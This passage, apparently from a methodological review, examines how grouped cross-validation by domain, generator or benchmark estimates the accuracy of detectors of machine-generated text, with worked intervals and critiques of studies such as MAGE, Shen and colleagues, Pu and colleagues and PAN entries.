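A university worried about the next OpenAI release might group models by generation instead of by company, because detectors trained on earlier GPT models did poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5.

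Datasets can also share texts or sources. The SemEval 2024 and COLING 2025 collections both include texts from M4, so all three belong in one group. HC3 and MAGE both contain answers to questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum, so training on MAGE already covers one of HC3's five domains. When Shen and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, they removed any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. This removes copied passages, but not different texts from the same forum.

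### Human texts when only the generator is new

Leaving out a domain removes both its human and machine texts. Human texts don't belong to any generator, so a developer who leaves out a generator has to split the human texts between training and testing herself. If she trains on all of them and reuses some for testing, the detector may have memorised them, and its false positive rate will look too low.

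A researcher can set aside a fifth of the human documents before training, together with every machine text based on them. In each fold, she trains on the remaining human documents and their machine versions, excluding those by the left-out generator. She tests on the human documents she set aside and the left-out generator's versions of them. If she left out OPT from MAGE's continuations without also splitting by document, the opening of every OPT test text could appear in training, both in the human original and in other models' versions.

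When folds leave out generators, they can all use the same human test texts. The false positive rate then varies between folds only because the detectors differ. Seven folds would cover seven families of machine writing but only one sample of human writing, so leaving out generators is a poor way to learn how often a detector will flag people who write in an unfamiliar genre.

### Keeping the left-out group out of every decision

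The left-out group must not influence any choice about the detector, including its threshold, its settings, when training stops and how its features are scaled. *C-HAT-Bench* breaks this rule for thresholds. For each pair of training and test conditions, it uses the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the labelled test texts. The resulting accuracy helps compare how well detectors separate the classes, but a developer could not have chosen that threshold before seeing the labelled test texts.

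MAGE shows how much a threshold can change the result. Its Longformer had an average recall of 68.4% on left-out domains, recognising 98.8% of the machine texts but only 38.1% of the human ones. The researchers then adjusted the threshold with 0.1% of the data from those domains, which for one domain meant four texts. Average recall rose to 81.8%, and recall on human texts to 82.9%. The higher average applies only to a user who can label a few texts from the new domain.

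Han and colleagues exclude the left-out domain from both the training and validation texts, and fix the threshold before testing. But their validation texts come from the same nine domains as the training texts, so the threshold is tuned to those domains. A developer could instead tune on domains the detector wasn't trained on, by leaving out a second domain in each round and choosing the settings that work best on it. With ten domains, the developer would have to train 45 detectors for each setting, one for each pair of left-out domains, plus ten for the final test.

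A researcher can also break the rule by choosing between methods after seeing their scores on the left-out groups. Shen and colleagues tested several ways of combining two detectors on the left-out MAGE domains and reported the best, which had a TPR of 0.690 at 1% FPR. That score may be partly luck, because it was the highest of several. Their plain RoBERTa's average of 0.588 doesn't have this problem, but they still set its threshold for 1% FPR using human texts from each left-out domain.

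### Leaving out a domain and a generator together

To imitate a collection where both the domain and the generators are new, a developer can arrange her machine texts in a grid of domains and generators and test on one cell at a time. With five domains and four generators there are 20 cells. If she tests on news by generator A, the grid looks like this:

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C | Generator D |
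|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | test | unused | unused | unused |
| Essays | unused | train | train | train |
| Reviews | unused | train | train | train |
| Fiction | unused | train | train | train |
| Abstracts | unused | train | train | train |

She trains on the 12 cells that share neither the domain nor the generator of the test cell. She leaves out the other seven, three with news by other generators and four with generator A's writing in other domains, because the detector would otherwise see the test cell's domain and generator in training. She puts human-written news in the test set and human texts from the other four domains in the training set.

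A full crossed test requires 20 detectors, each trained on only 60% of the cells, so some of the drop in score may come from having less training data. This can be checked with a comparison detector trained on the same number of texts drawn from all 20 cells and tested on texts not used in its training. The 20 results are far from independent, because one difficult domain lowers four of them and one difficult generator lowers five.

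El Attar and colleagues ran 70 tests crossed in this way, each leaving out one domain and one family. According to one table in their paper, they trained on everything except the tested pair, which would be 69 of the 70 pairs. But the text says they excluded all data from that domain and all data from that family, which leaves 54. Average macro-F1 was 0.602, slightly below the 0.624 for a new family alone. The 0.800 for a new domain alone isn't comparable, because that test had a different balance of human and machine texts.

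### Leave-one-out tests from MAGE to 2026

MAGE made grouped cross-validation common in research on detectors. Its 2023 paper defines eight test settings, two of which use this method. One trains seven detectors, each without text from one model family, and the other trains ten, each without text from one domain. The Longformer detector's average recall fell from 90.5% to 86.6% on unseen model families, a much smaller loss than on unseen domains.

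In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same seven families to test a detector meant to suppress cues specific to one generator. They first removed seven models that closely resembled others, which left 20. They then sampled the texts so that the families had similar sizes and the domains kept their original proportions, and matched each family with an equal number of human texts. They don't say whether any human texts appear in more than one family's set. If some do, the detectors may have been tested on human texts from their training data.

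The table shows accuracy on each left-out family for a fine-tuned BERT and for Pu and colleagues' detector, which is built on BERT. The last column repeats the test of their detector on the full MAGE data:

| Family left out | BERT | Pu and colleagues | Pu and colleagues, full MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
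| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 88.1% | 91.8% |

Scores vary far more with the choice of generator family than with the choice of detector. Pu and colleagues' detector scores between 68.9% and 97.2% depending on the family, while its average lead over BERT is 3.8 points. The paper's headline gain of up to 24.2 points is over the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT on GLM.

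The table is still good evidence that the new detector beats BERT, because a family that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The new detector scores higher in all seven folds, and a rough 95% interval for its average lead is 1 to 7 points. Grouped cross-validation can therefore compare two detectors more precisely than it can predict how well either will do.

The paper also reports F1, but some of those scores can't be right. It reports 57.3% accuracy and an F1 of 74.9% for Fast-DetectGPT on FLAN-T5. On a balanced test set, a detector with that accuracy can have an F1 of at most 70.1%.

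The last column suggests why related models should stay together. FLAN-T5 gained more from the full data than any other family, 8.5 points with the new detector and 9.6 with BERT. The full data restored seven models, two of which were versions of T0, a model related to FLAN-T5. Pu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to similar generators in the full data, though the larger amount of training text may also have helped.

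The difficulty of a model family, like that of a domain, depends on the detector. EleutherAI's models were the easiest to detect here but caused the largest loss for El Attar and colleagues' detector.

### What ten domains reveal about an eleventh

Shen and colleagues' test on MAGE is a good example of how to read the results. They split every domain 80:20 once. In each round, they trained on the larger parts of nine domains and tested on up to 500 human and 500 machine texts from the smaller part of the tenth. The middle column of this table gives their TPR at 1% FPR. The last column comes from the same kind of test by Han and colleagues, also with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and shows the share of human texts it flagged at a threshold set on the other nine domains:

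| Domain left out | TPR at 1% FPR | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 0.866 | 40% |
| SciGen | 0.720 | 60% |
| SQuAD | 0.692 | 65% |
| ELI5 | 0.662 | 36% |
| TLDR | 0.626 | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 0.602 | 63% |
| WritingPrompts | 0.552 | 48% |
| Yelp | 0.508 | 64% |
| ROCStories | 0.374 | 92% |
| XSum | 0.274 | 87% |
| Mean | 0.588 | 63% |

The ten TPRs have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.17. If the domains were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the average over all such domains would be

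$$0.588 \pm 2.26\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}, \quad\text{or } 0.46 \text{ to } 0.71$$

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution and allows for having only ten values. The corresponding interval for the TPR on one new domain is

$$0.588 \pm 2.26\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}, \quad\text{or } 0.18 \text{ to } 0.99$$

An editor who wants to check cookery books needs the second interval because she will use the detector on only one kind of text. Good results on other kinds would raise the average but wouldn't help her. According to the second interval, the detector might catch almost all machine-written cookery books or fewer than one in five.

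Both intervals are approximate. MAGE's domains were chosen from existing datasets, so they aren't a random sample of what people write. Any two of the ten detectors share eight of their nine training domains, which makes their results dependent. A TPR can't go above 1, so a normal distribution fits badly near 1. Shen and colleagues trained each detector from a single random seed, so some of the spread may come from the choice of seed.

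A cruder calculation can be done without assuming a normal distribution. If an eleventh domain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below XSum's 0.274, the lowest of the ten scores, and a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of scoring between the lowest and the highest.

More texts per domain would barely narrow these intervals, because almost all the spread in TPR comes from real differences between domains, or between the detectors trained without them. With 500 machine texts, sampling error typically moves a domain's TPR by about 0.02, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance between domains. The threshold also adds noise because it depends on about five human texts. But even if both sources of noise together moved each TPR by 0.06, testing on unlimited texts would reduce the standard deviation between domains only from 0.17 to 0.16.

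With 40 domains and the same standard deviation, the interval for the average would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.05 on either side. The interval for a single new domain would still extend 0.35 on either side, because that domain could be as unusual as any of the 40.

The problem is worse when the groups are whole datasets, because few developers have many datasets. In one version of Shen and colleagues' leave-one-benchmark-out test, each detector was trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. The AUROC was 0.968 on IntelLabs, 0.592 on MAGE, 0.764 on FAID and 0.777 on MIRAGE. The mean is 0.775, but the same formula gives an interval for a fifth dataset of 0.23 to 1.32, which is wider than AUROC's full range of 0 to 1.

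### Reporting the worst group

An average score can hide a group for which the detector is unusable. Han and colleagues' own detector correctly recognised 61.5% of human texts on average when the domain was new, but only 25.7% on XSum and 13.9% on ROCStories. At that last rate, it would mislabel about six in seven human-written five-sentence stories as machine-generated. Developers should report the worst group's score next to the average, and preferably the score for every group.

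The worst group's score tends to fall as a developer adds groups, so a detector tested on 20 domains will usually have a lower minimum than the same detector tested on five. A small group can also score worst by chance. Neither effect explains the results for ROCStories and XSum. Each has over 3,000 human texts in Han and colleagues' tests, and they are also the two worst domains for Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa. MAGE's Longformer performed worst on the same two domains and TLDR, often labelling their human texts as machine-written.

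## How well does grouped cross-validation predict the score on a new collection?

On average, grouped cross-validation should slightly underestimate a detector's score on a new collection if the collection comes from the same population of sources as the training data. In the fullest direct test, on heart recordings, it removed nearly all of the overestimation seen with ordinary cross-validation, though single estimates could still be far off. The evidence on text detectors is thinner and less encouraging. Leaving out each of one benchmark's domains in turn gave an average TPR of 0.588 at 1% FPR, while a detector trained on the whole benchmark had TPRs between 0.04 and 0.90 on four other benchmarks.

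### When the estimate is unbiased

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what the method estimates. In their model, each source is a random draw from a population of sources, and each text is a random draw from its source. Any of the $G$ sources could then equally well have been the last one drawn, so leaving one out reproduces the situation of a detector that meets a new source after training on $G-1$ others:

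$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{S}_{\text{group}}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[S(f_{G-1},\, T_{\text{new}})\big]$$

Here $f_{G-1}$ is a detector trained on $G-1$ sources and $T_{\text{new}}$ is a set of test texts from another source in the same population. The developer will use a detector trained on all $G$ sources, which should do a little better, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic.

Grouped cross-validation overestimates the error most when there are few sources. Suppose a detector's average error rate on a new source is 10% plus 20% divided by the number of training sources. With three sources, grouped cross-validation would train on two at a time and estimate an error rate of 20%, while the final detector, trained on all three, would have an error rate of 16.7%. With ten sources, the estimate would be 12.2% and the final detector's error rate would be 12%.

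Geras and Sutton tested grouped cross-validation on text, though not on detectors. They trained a simple word-based classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and treated ten product types as sources, with 2,000 reviews each. They repeatedly drew a few product types for training and one more as the new source. Random folds underestimated the error rate on the new source, and grouped folds slightly overestimated it. With more product types or more reviews, the grouped estimate approached the true error on new types, while the random-fold estimate converged to a wrong value.

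Geras and Sutton also proved that a single run of grouped cross-validation, like one with random folds, can't give an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Formulas designed for random folds are especially inaccurate here because they count differences in error between sources as noise. Geras and Sutton proposed a better formula, but it estimates how much the result would vary with other texts from the same sources. That variance shrinks towards zero as texts accumulate, while the uncertainty about a new source does not, as the calculation from MAGE's ten domains showed.

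Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, object that the theory assumes sources of equal size, which is often unrealistic. They also criticize the effect of pooling sources for training. In their example, three sources have averages of $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, and the model predicts the average of its training data. When the middle source is left out, the outer two cancel, so the error doesn't depend on how far apart the sources are. They propose training on one source at a time and weighting the results by source size. But the cancellation is a real benefit of training on varied sources, so the estimate should include it if the developer will pool her data. Their definition also assumes that new data come from one of the known sources, so it doesn't address an unfamiliar one.

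For text detectors, the assumption of random sampling fails most clearly, because a generator released next year isn't a random pick from the population that produced the last ten. Companies train new models on different data and by different methods, and often try to change how the models write. Leaving out an old generator usually leaves both older and newer ones in the training data, while the next release will be newer than all of them. The theory doesn't give the size or direction of the resulting error. The PAN-trained classifier that Pudasaini and colleagues tested on three later models did much worse than usual on one and slightly better on the other two.

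### A direct test on heart recordings

To check an estimation method, researchers have to estimate a model's score on a new source and then measure the actual score. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) did this with 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources: three in China, one in the United States and one mostly in Germany. The models had to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm.

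The researchers set one source aside as the new hospital. On the other four they ran ordinary four-fold cross-validation, with the recordings mixed at random, and leave-source-out cross-validation, with one source per fold. They then trained a final model on all four, measured its AUROC on the fifth source and subtracted this from each estimate. They repeated the procedure with each source in turn as the new one. The table shows the errors in the estimates of AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses. RMSE, the root mean square error, combines the average error with its spread:

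| Model | Four-fold, average error | Four-fold, SD | Four-fold, RMSE | Leave-source-out, average error | Leave-source-out, SD | Leave-source-out, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

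Ordinary four-fold cross-validation overestimated every model's score. The leave-source-out estimates had almost no average error, but they varied more for three of the four models. A second version of the metric, which pools the diagnoses before computing AUROC, gave similar results. The four-fold estimates were 0.06 to 0.18 too high, while the leave-source-out estimates were within about 0.02 of the true score on average but varied more for all four models. Leave-source-out had the lower RMSE in all eight comparisons, although its advantage for the transformer was small.

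The near-zero average error is weak evidence of accuracy, because the design almost guarantees it. Over the five repetitions, each source is the new hospital once and a left-out fold four times. An unusually difficult source therefore lowers the average estimate and the average true score by the same amount. The remaining error comes from the difference between training on three sources and training on four, which was evidently small. This result confirms the theory for interchangeable sources, but it can't show that a sixth hospital would resemble the first five.

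The spread matters more to someone with a single new hospital. For the residual network, the typical error of 0.137 is more than a quarter of the distance between chance and a perfect AUROC. Five repetitions give only a rough measure of the spread, especially because the Chinese sources supplied over 70% of the recordings.

Leinonen and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of a recording. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. A detector's developer can run the same check on human-written texts. If a classifier can easily tell which collection a text came from, random folds are likely to give too high a score.

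No published study appears to have made the full comparison for detectors of machine-generated text. A crude substitute uses the four benchmarks that Shen and colleagues left out one at a time, predicting the AUROC on each from the average of the other three. The prediction would have been almost exactly right for MIRAGE, 0.015 too high for FAID, 0.24 too high for MAGE and 0.26 too low for IntelLabs. These four errors necessarily average zero. A proper test would also remove the target benchmark from the training data behind the other three scores.

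### Groups from one benchmark have too much in common

Most grouped estimates for detectors leave out parts of a single benchmark. The results that Shen and colleagues obtained with MAGE allow a comparison between such an estimate and several outside collections. All the detectors in this table are the larger RoBERTa. For the first row, the researchers trained on nine of MAGE's domains at a time, and for the others they trained on all ten:

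| Test texts | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE's domains, left out in turn (average) | 0.934 | 0.588 |
| MAGE's extra test set, with four new domains and GPT-4 | 0.969 | not reported |
| HC3 (average of five domains) | 0.988 | 0.896 |
| IntelLabs | 0.931 | 0.529 |
| MIRAGE | 0.787 | 0.242 |
| FAID | 0.718 | 0.038 |

The estimate from MAGE's own domains was slightly below the score on the extra test set, which the same team built with new domains and a new generator. For collections built by other teams, the estimate was far below the score on HC3, fairly close on IntelLabs, and far above the scores on MIRAGE and FAID.

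HC3 resembles part of MAGE. MAGE's generators include GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and both collections draw on Reddit's ELI5 forum. The detector caught 92.4% of the machine texts in HC3's ELI5 part, while the detector trained without MAGE's ELI5 texts had caught only 66.2% of the machine texts in MAGE's ELI5 part.

The ten MAGE scores gave a rough 95% interval for one new domain, and FAID's 0.038 is well below the interval's lower end of 0.18. MIRAGE's 0.242 is inside the interval but below the score for MAGE's worst domain. If the four outside benchmarks were random draws from the same population as MAGE's domains, two or more would score below all ten domains about one time in 15. This suggests that the benchmarks come from a different population but doesn't establish it, particularly as FAID also defines machine text differently.

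A simple model explains why the estimate from one benchmark can mislead. Let a detector's score on a domain be

$$S = \mu + b + d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b$ is the effect of the benchmark and $d$ is the effect of the domain. The value of $b$ depends on the generators, the prompts, the cleaning of the texts, the rules for labelling them and anything else that the benchmark's builders did in the same way throughout. All ten MAGE domains share one value of $b$. Their scores reveal how much $d$ varies, but contain no information about how much $b$ does. Adding an eleventh domain to MAGE wouldn't help, whereas a second benchmark would.

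Leaving out MAGE's domains also keeps the generators fixed, while leaving out its generators, as Pu and colleagues did, keeps the domains fixed.

A test that leaves out generators within one corpus can show a very small loss. *LLMTrace* (2025) used a corpus in English and Russian to train a detector without any texts from one provider's models, then tested it on texts from one of those models. When this was done for Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama, the F1 for machine text fell by less than 1.5% each time. The paper concludes that the corpus's variety lets a detector learn universal markers of machine writing. The detector could also have learned markers of how the researchers prompted all the generators or collected the human texts, and this test can't rule that out. The DeepSeek model in the test is also a version of Qwen trained further on DeepSeek's output, so any Qwen texts left in the training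 data came from a closely related model.

### Choosing a detector and estimating its score

Developers also use validation scores to choose between detectors, settings or stages of training. The scores can all be 20 points too high and still be useful for this, as long as the best option ranks first. But an estimate that is right on average can be too noisy to show which of two similar detectors is better.

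Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of making the choice, using a software testbed called DomainBed. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. For each training method and each left-out test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and selected one in three ways:

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the settings that do best on those images. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
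- Leave-one-domain-out validation runs grouped cross-validation on the training domains and picks the settings with the best average. It assumes, like Geras and Sutton, that domains are draws from one population.
- Test-domain validation picks the settings that do best on images from the test domain itself. The researchers call this an oracle and don't accept it as a fair way to report results.

They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. For ordinary training on the pooled domains, the average accuracy on new domains was as follows:

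| How the settings were chosen | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 70.7% |

The grouped method chose worse settings than ordinary validation did. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label but the relationship reverses in one of three domains. With one domain reserved for testing, the grouped method trains on one of the remaining two and validates on the other. If colour predicts opposite labels in those two, the method favours settings that learn little from colour, even when colour would have helped in the test domain. On the other six datasets, the two methods differed by less than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against concluding that ordinary validation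 is the right method.

In a later reply, *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the lowest validation error is the wrong target. They proved that demanding a lower error on known domains can never reduce, and may increase, the smallest achievable mismatch between a model's internal representations of known and new domains. They therefore chose models by a weighted sum of validation error and the mismatch among the known domains. This picked a better model for 7 of 12 training methods on one DomainBed dataset, 8 on another and 9 on Colored MNIST. However, average accuracy over the 12 methods fell by 0.4 points on the first dataset and rose by only 0.5 on the second. On the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, it rose from 10.2% to 11.4%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

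These results are for images, and text detectors may behave differently. The best evidence from text comes from the PAN competitions. In Condrey's system for reasoning texts, the added vocabulary measures helped a lot in ordinary validation but hardly at all on the test. Condrey calls this the "validation illusion" and gives a second example from a task of judging whether reasoning texts were safe. The model with the highest validation F1 (0.834) scored only 0.448 on the test. Condrey describes this as the lowest test F1, but the paper's results include two simpler methods that scored 0.362 and 0.350 on the test, after 0.502 and 0.624 in validation. A fourth method scored 0.793 in validation and had the best test score of the four, 0.500. Validation therefore ranked the two better methods above the two worse ones but reversed the order within each pair.

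Macko (2025), in *mdok of KInIT*, describes a way around the problem. The 2,000 texts from other datasets that Macko used to choose between versions, called MIX2k, cover 75 generators and seven languages. The table compares scores on MIX2k with scores on PAN's official validation texts, using the mean of PAN's five measures:

| Detector | Official validation | MIX2k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.588 |
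| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.9996 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.999 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.9996 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.999 | 0.632 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.643 |

The official scores of the five fine-tuned models are too close to support a choice. One of the two models tied for first came last on MIX2k, where Binoculars beat all five. Macko chose the largest Qwen model and retrained it for the competition. Even on MIX2k the choice wasn't clear-cut, because that model's accuracy was only 2.5 points above the smallest model's, or about 1.6 standard errors with 2,000 texts.

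The retrained detector scored 0.696 on MIX2k and won the competition with 0.989. MIX2k predicted the competition score much less accurately than the official validation set did, because PAN's test set had the same genres as the training data. MIX2k may still have been the better guide for choosing a model, but we can't tell because Macko didn't enter the other four models.

### How a held-out collection wears out

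When a developer chooses the detector that scores highest on a collection, that score overestimates the detector's accuracy on average. Suppose she tests 20 detectors on 1,000 held-out texts, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 75%. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 77.6% on average, which is 2.6 points above its true accuracy.

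With 10,000 texts, the excess would shrink from 2.6 points to 0.8. But a detector can also suit one collection by chance, for example because its tokenizer drops a misleading kind of formatting. If this luck has a standard deviation of 3 points between detectors, picking the best of 20 adds more than 5 points to the chosen detector's score that won't carry over to the next collection. More texts from the same collection wouldn't reduce this excess.

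The score becomes an even less reliable estimate for new collections when the developer changes the detector in response to its errors. If the detector flags many human-written recipes, she may sensibly add recipes to the training data and test again. The detector may well improve, but later scores on that collection measure how well she has fixed the faults it revealed. The collection has become a validation set, even if none of its text was used for training.

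Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this effect in their oracle tests by allowing only 20 queries per training method, one for each combination of settings. They also didn't use accuracy on the test domain to choose when to stop training. They mention a stricter technique from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which adds random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it, so that she can't act on tiny differences. The noise protects against overfitting to the particular texts in a collection, but not against a detector that suits the whole collection unusually well.

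Competitions have the same problem when teams can submit many versions. Condrey submitted 11 configurations to the main PAN detection task in 2026 and highlights the best, which had an AUROC of 0.891. The next best in the paper's table had 0.880, and two others had about 0.7. The problem develops more slowly on public benchmarks, but it affects more research. Researchers have tested detectors on MAGE's left-out domains since 2023, and a method that does badly there is less likely to be published. The published scores can therefore be too high even if every researcher ran the test only once.

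### A final test newer than the training data

In the safest final test, the developer fixes the detector and its threshold, then gathers a new collection of texts and scores it once. The new texts can't have influenced her choices, and they come from newer generators than the training texts, just as texts will when the detector is in use.

The test by Pudasaini and colleagues on three later models followed part of this plan but included no human texts. New human texts are harder to get, because a text from 2026 may have been written with a chatbot's help. A developer can't rely on the publication date to show that a person wrote a text, as builders of older corpora did, and may have to pay people to write under supervision. Those people and their assignments may differ from the writers and texts the detector will be used on.

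A developer with several years of dated texts can also run the test on past years. She trains the detector on everything up to the end of 2023 and tests it on 2024, then trains on everything up to the end of 2024 and tests on 2025. Each round measures how much accuracy the detector loses in a year. Unlike leave-one-generator-out, this method never trains on a generator released in the test year or later. There are few rounds, though, so one unusual release can dominate the average.

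On PAN's yearly test sets, the AUROC of Condrey's best configuration in the main detection task was 0.09 lower in 2026 than in 2025. The organisers may have made the later test harder in other ways, so its later date may not explain the whole difference. A dated test is also useful only briefly, because developers can train and tune on its texts as soon as the organisers release them.

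## Do broader training data or other kinds of detector narrow the gap?

Researchers have tried to narrow the generalisation gap with more varied training data, a few labelled texts from the new domain, new training methods and detectors that need no training. Most of these remedies raise scores by only a few points, and few have been tested on a collection that had no influence on their design. The largest gains come from training on labelled texts that resemble the test texts, but a domain for which the developer has such texts is no longer unseen.

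### Pooling benchmarks

One obvious remedy is to train on several benchmarks at once, as Shen and colleagues did when they left out one of their four benchmarks at a time. The table shows the AUROC of their best pooled detector, a large RoBERTa, next to the detectors they had trained on one benchmark each:

| Benchmark left out | Trained on one other benchmark, average of three | Best of those three | Pooled | Trained on the benchmark itself |
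|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MAGE | 0.563 | 0.605 | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.789 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.976 |

The detector trained on pooled data beats the average single-benchmark detector every time, by 0.02 to 0.08. The average is the fair comparison because a developer can't know in advance which benchmark will transfer best. But some of the single-benchmark detectors used the smaller RoBERTa. When Shen and colleagues trained the smaller model on the pooled data, it averaged 0.785 over the four targets, compared with 0.780 for the single-benchmark detectors and 0.826 for the large pooled model. Much of the apparent benefit of pooling may therefore come from model size.

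On MAGE, even the large pooled detector did worse than OpenAI's 2019 detector, which had an AUROC of 0.725. The researchers report only AUROC for this test, which may overstate the pooled detectors' performance, as it did for the MIRAGE detector on FAID.

Adding more training data from one source can make a detector worse on texts from other sources. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a signal and looks for rhythms in it. They trained it on a basic part of RAID and then on a larger part with more sampling settings and disguised texts. Training on the larger part raised AUROC on RAID from 0.836 to 0.979, but lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06 on texts from another benchmark, written by versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

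David found signs that pooling training data can hurt detection even when the detector has trained on every generator in the test. He trained one detector on four OpenAI models and another on those four plus four Anthropic models. At a 0.1% FPR, the first caught 73% of GPT-4o's texts on average and the second 38%. David suggests that the more varied data gave the detector conflicting signals. However, the second average comes from three training runs in which the detector caught 8%, 16% and 90% of the texts, so chance could explain the difference. When he fixed the TPR at 90% and compared FPRs, the detector trained on all eight models did better on two of the four OpenAI models.

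### Choosing which texts to pool

Pooling datasets can also create a shortcut. If one dataset is mostly human-written and another mostly machine-written, a detector can reduce its training loss just by recognising which dataset a text came from. Thorat combined three datasets with this kind of imbalance for PAN 2026. Machine-written texts made up 15% of the largest dataset, DACTYL, and 82% of another, MAGA-Bench. A detector that could only tell the three datasets apart would label about 80% of the 1.17 million texts correctly.

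Thorat did not balance the classes within each dataset but did filter out unusual texts. The filter consists of five tiny detectors, each trained on a different dataset. Each detector's last layer is partly random, so its scores for a text vary slightly between runs, and the spread measures its uncertainty. A tiny detector rejects a text if it is fairly confident and wrong, abstains if its uncertainty is extremely low or high, and otherwise accepts the text. Thorat kept the 86% of texts that had at least three acceptances and at most one rejection.

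Thorat then fine-tuned two larger models, DeBERTa-v3 and the newer ModernBERT, on the filtered texts. Thorat afterwards used about 26,000 labelled texts from 13 datasets to adjust ModernBERT's scores. The table gives the mean of PAN's five measures. ELOQUENT is a second test set from 2026.

| Detector | PAN 2025 test | PAN 2026 test | ELOQUENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.977 | 0.882 | 0.877 |
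| ModernBERT | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| ModernBERT, adjusted scores | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.911 |

The adjusted detector came second in the competition, 0.001 behind the winner. Thorat concludes that carefully selecting data can lead a detector to perform well on unfamiliar texts.

Thorat reports no detector trained on the unfiltered texts, so the results don't show that the filter helped. Macko's winning system from 2025, which the organisers entered as a baseline, scored 0.968 on the same test. The adjustment step also used 2,000 of PAN's own training texts from 2025, and it lowered the score on ELOQUENT. A developer who relied on the previous year's test would have picked DeBERTa, which was the worst of the three in 2026. Its AUROC on the 2026 test was still 0.989, so it ranked the texts well, but its scores no longer fitted the default threshold.

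The filter, the training and the adjustment used no texts from six other collections. The adjusted detector's mean score on these collections ranged from 0.83 to 0.97 and averaged 0.914, compared with an average of 0.981 on the test parts of its three training datasets. A gap of about 7 points is encouraging for such varied material, although Thorat may have consulted these collections while developing the system.

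### Adapting with ten labelled texts per class

Shen and colleagues concluded that more source data would not close the gap, and instead trained a detector to be easy to adapt to a new domain using a few labelled texts. They freeze a fine-tuned RoBERTa and insert small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, which hold about 0.7% of the parameters. They then practise adapting the detector on domains for which they already have data.

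In each practice round, they take ten human and ten machine texts from one source domain and adjust the trainable parameters $\theta$ in three small steps. They measure the loss of the adapted detector on other texts from that domain, and use the result to improve the starting point for the next round. With a single adjustment step, a round would be

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{ten}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla L_{\text{other}}(\theta')$$

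Here $L_{\text{ten}}$ is the loss on the ten texts per class, $L_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on the other texts, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. After 2,000 rounds, a few steps from the starting point should produce a good detector for any source domain. For a new domain, the researchers take the same three steps using ten labelled texts per class from that domain.

On MAGE's left-out domains, adaptation raised the average TPR at 1% FPR from 0.588 to 0.625. It helped a lot on XSum, where the TPR rose from 0.274 to 0.448, but on ELI5 the TPR fell from 0.662 to 0.484. The researchers then combined the original detector's score $p_o$ with the adapted detector's score $p_a$:

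$$\hat{p} = w\,p_o + (1-w)\,p_a, \qquad w = 2\,|p_o - 0.5|$$

The combination gives the original detector's score more weight when that detector is more confident. This rule, the best of several tried on these ten domains, raised the average TPR to 0.690 and improved on the original detector in nine of them.

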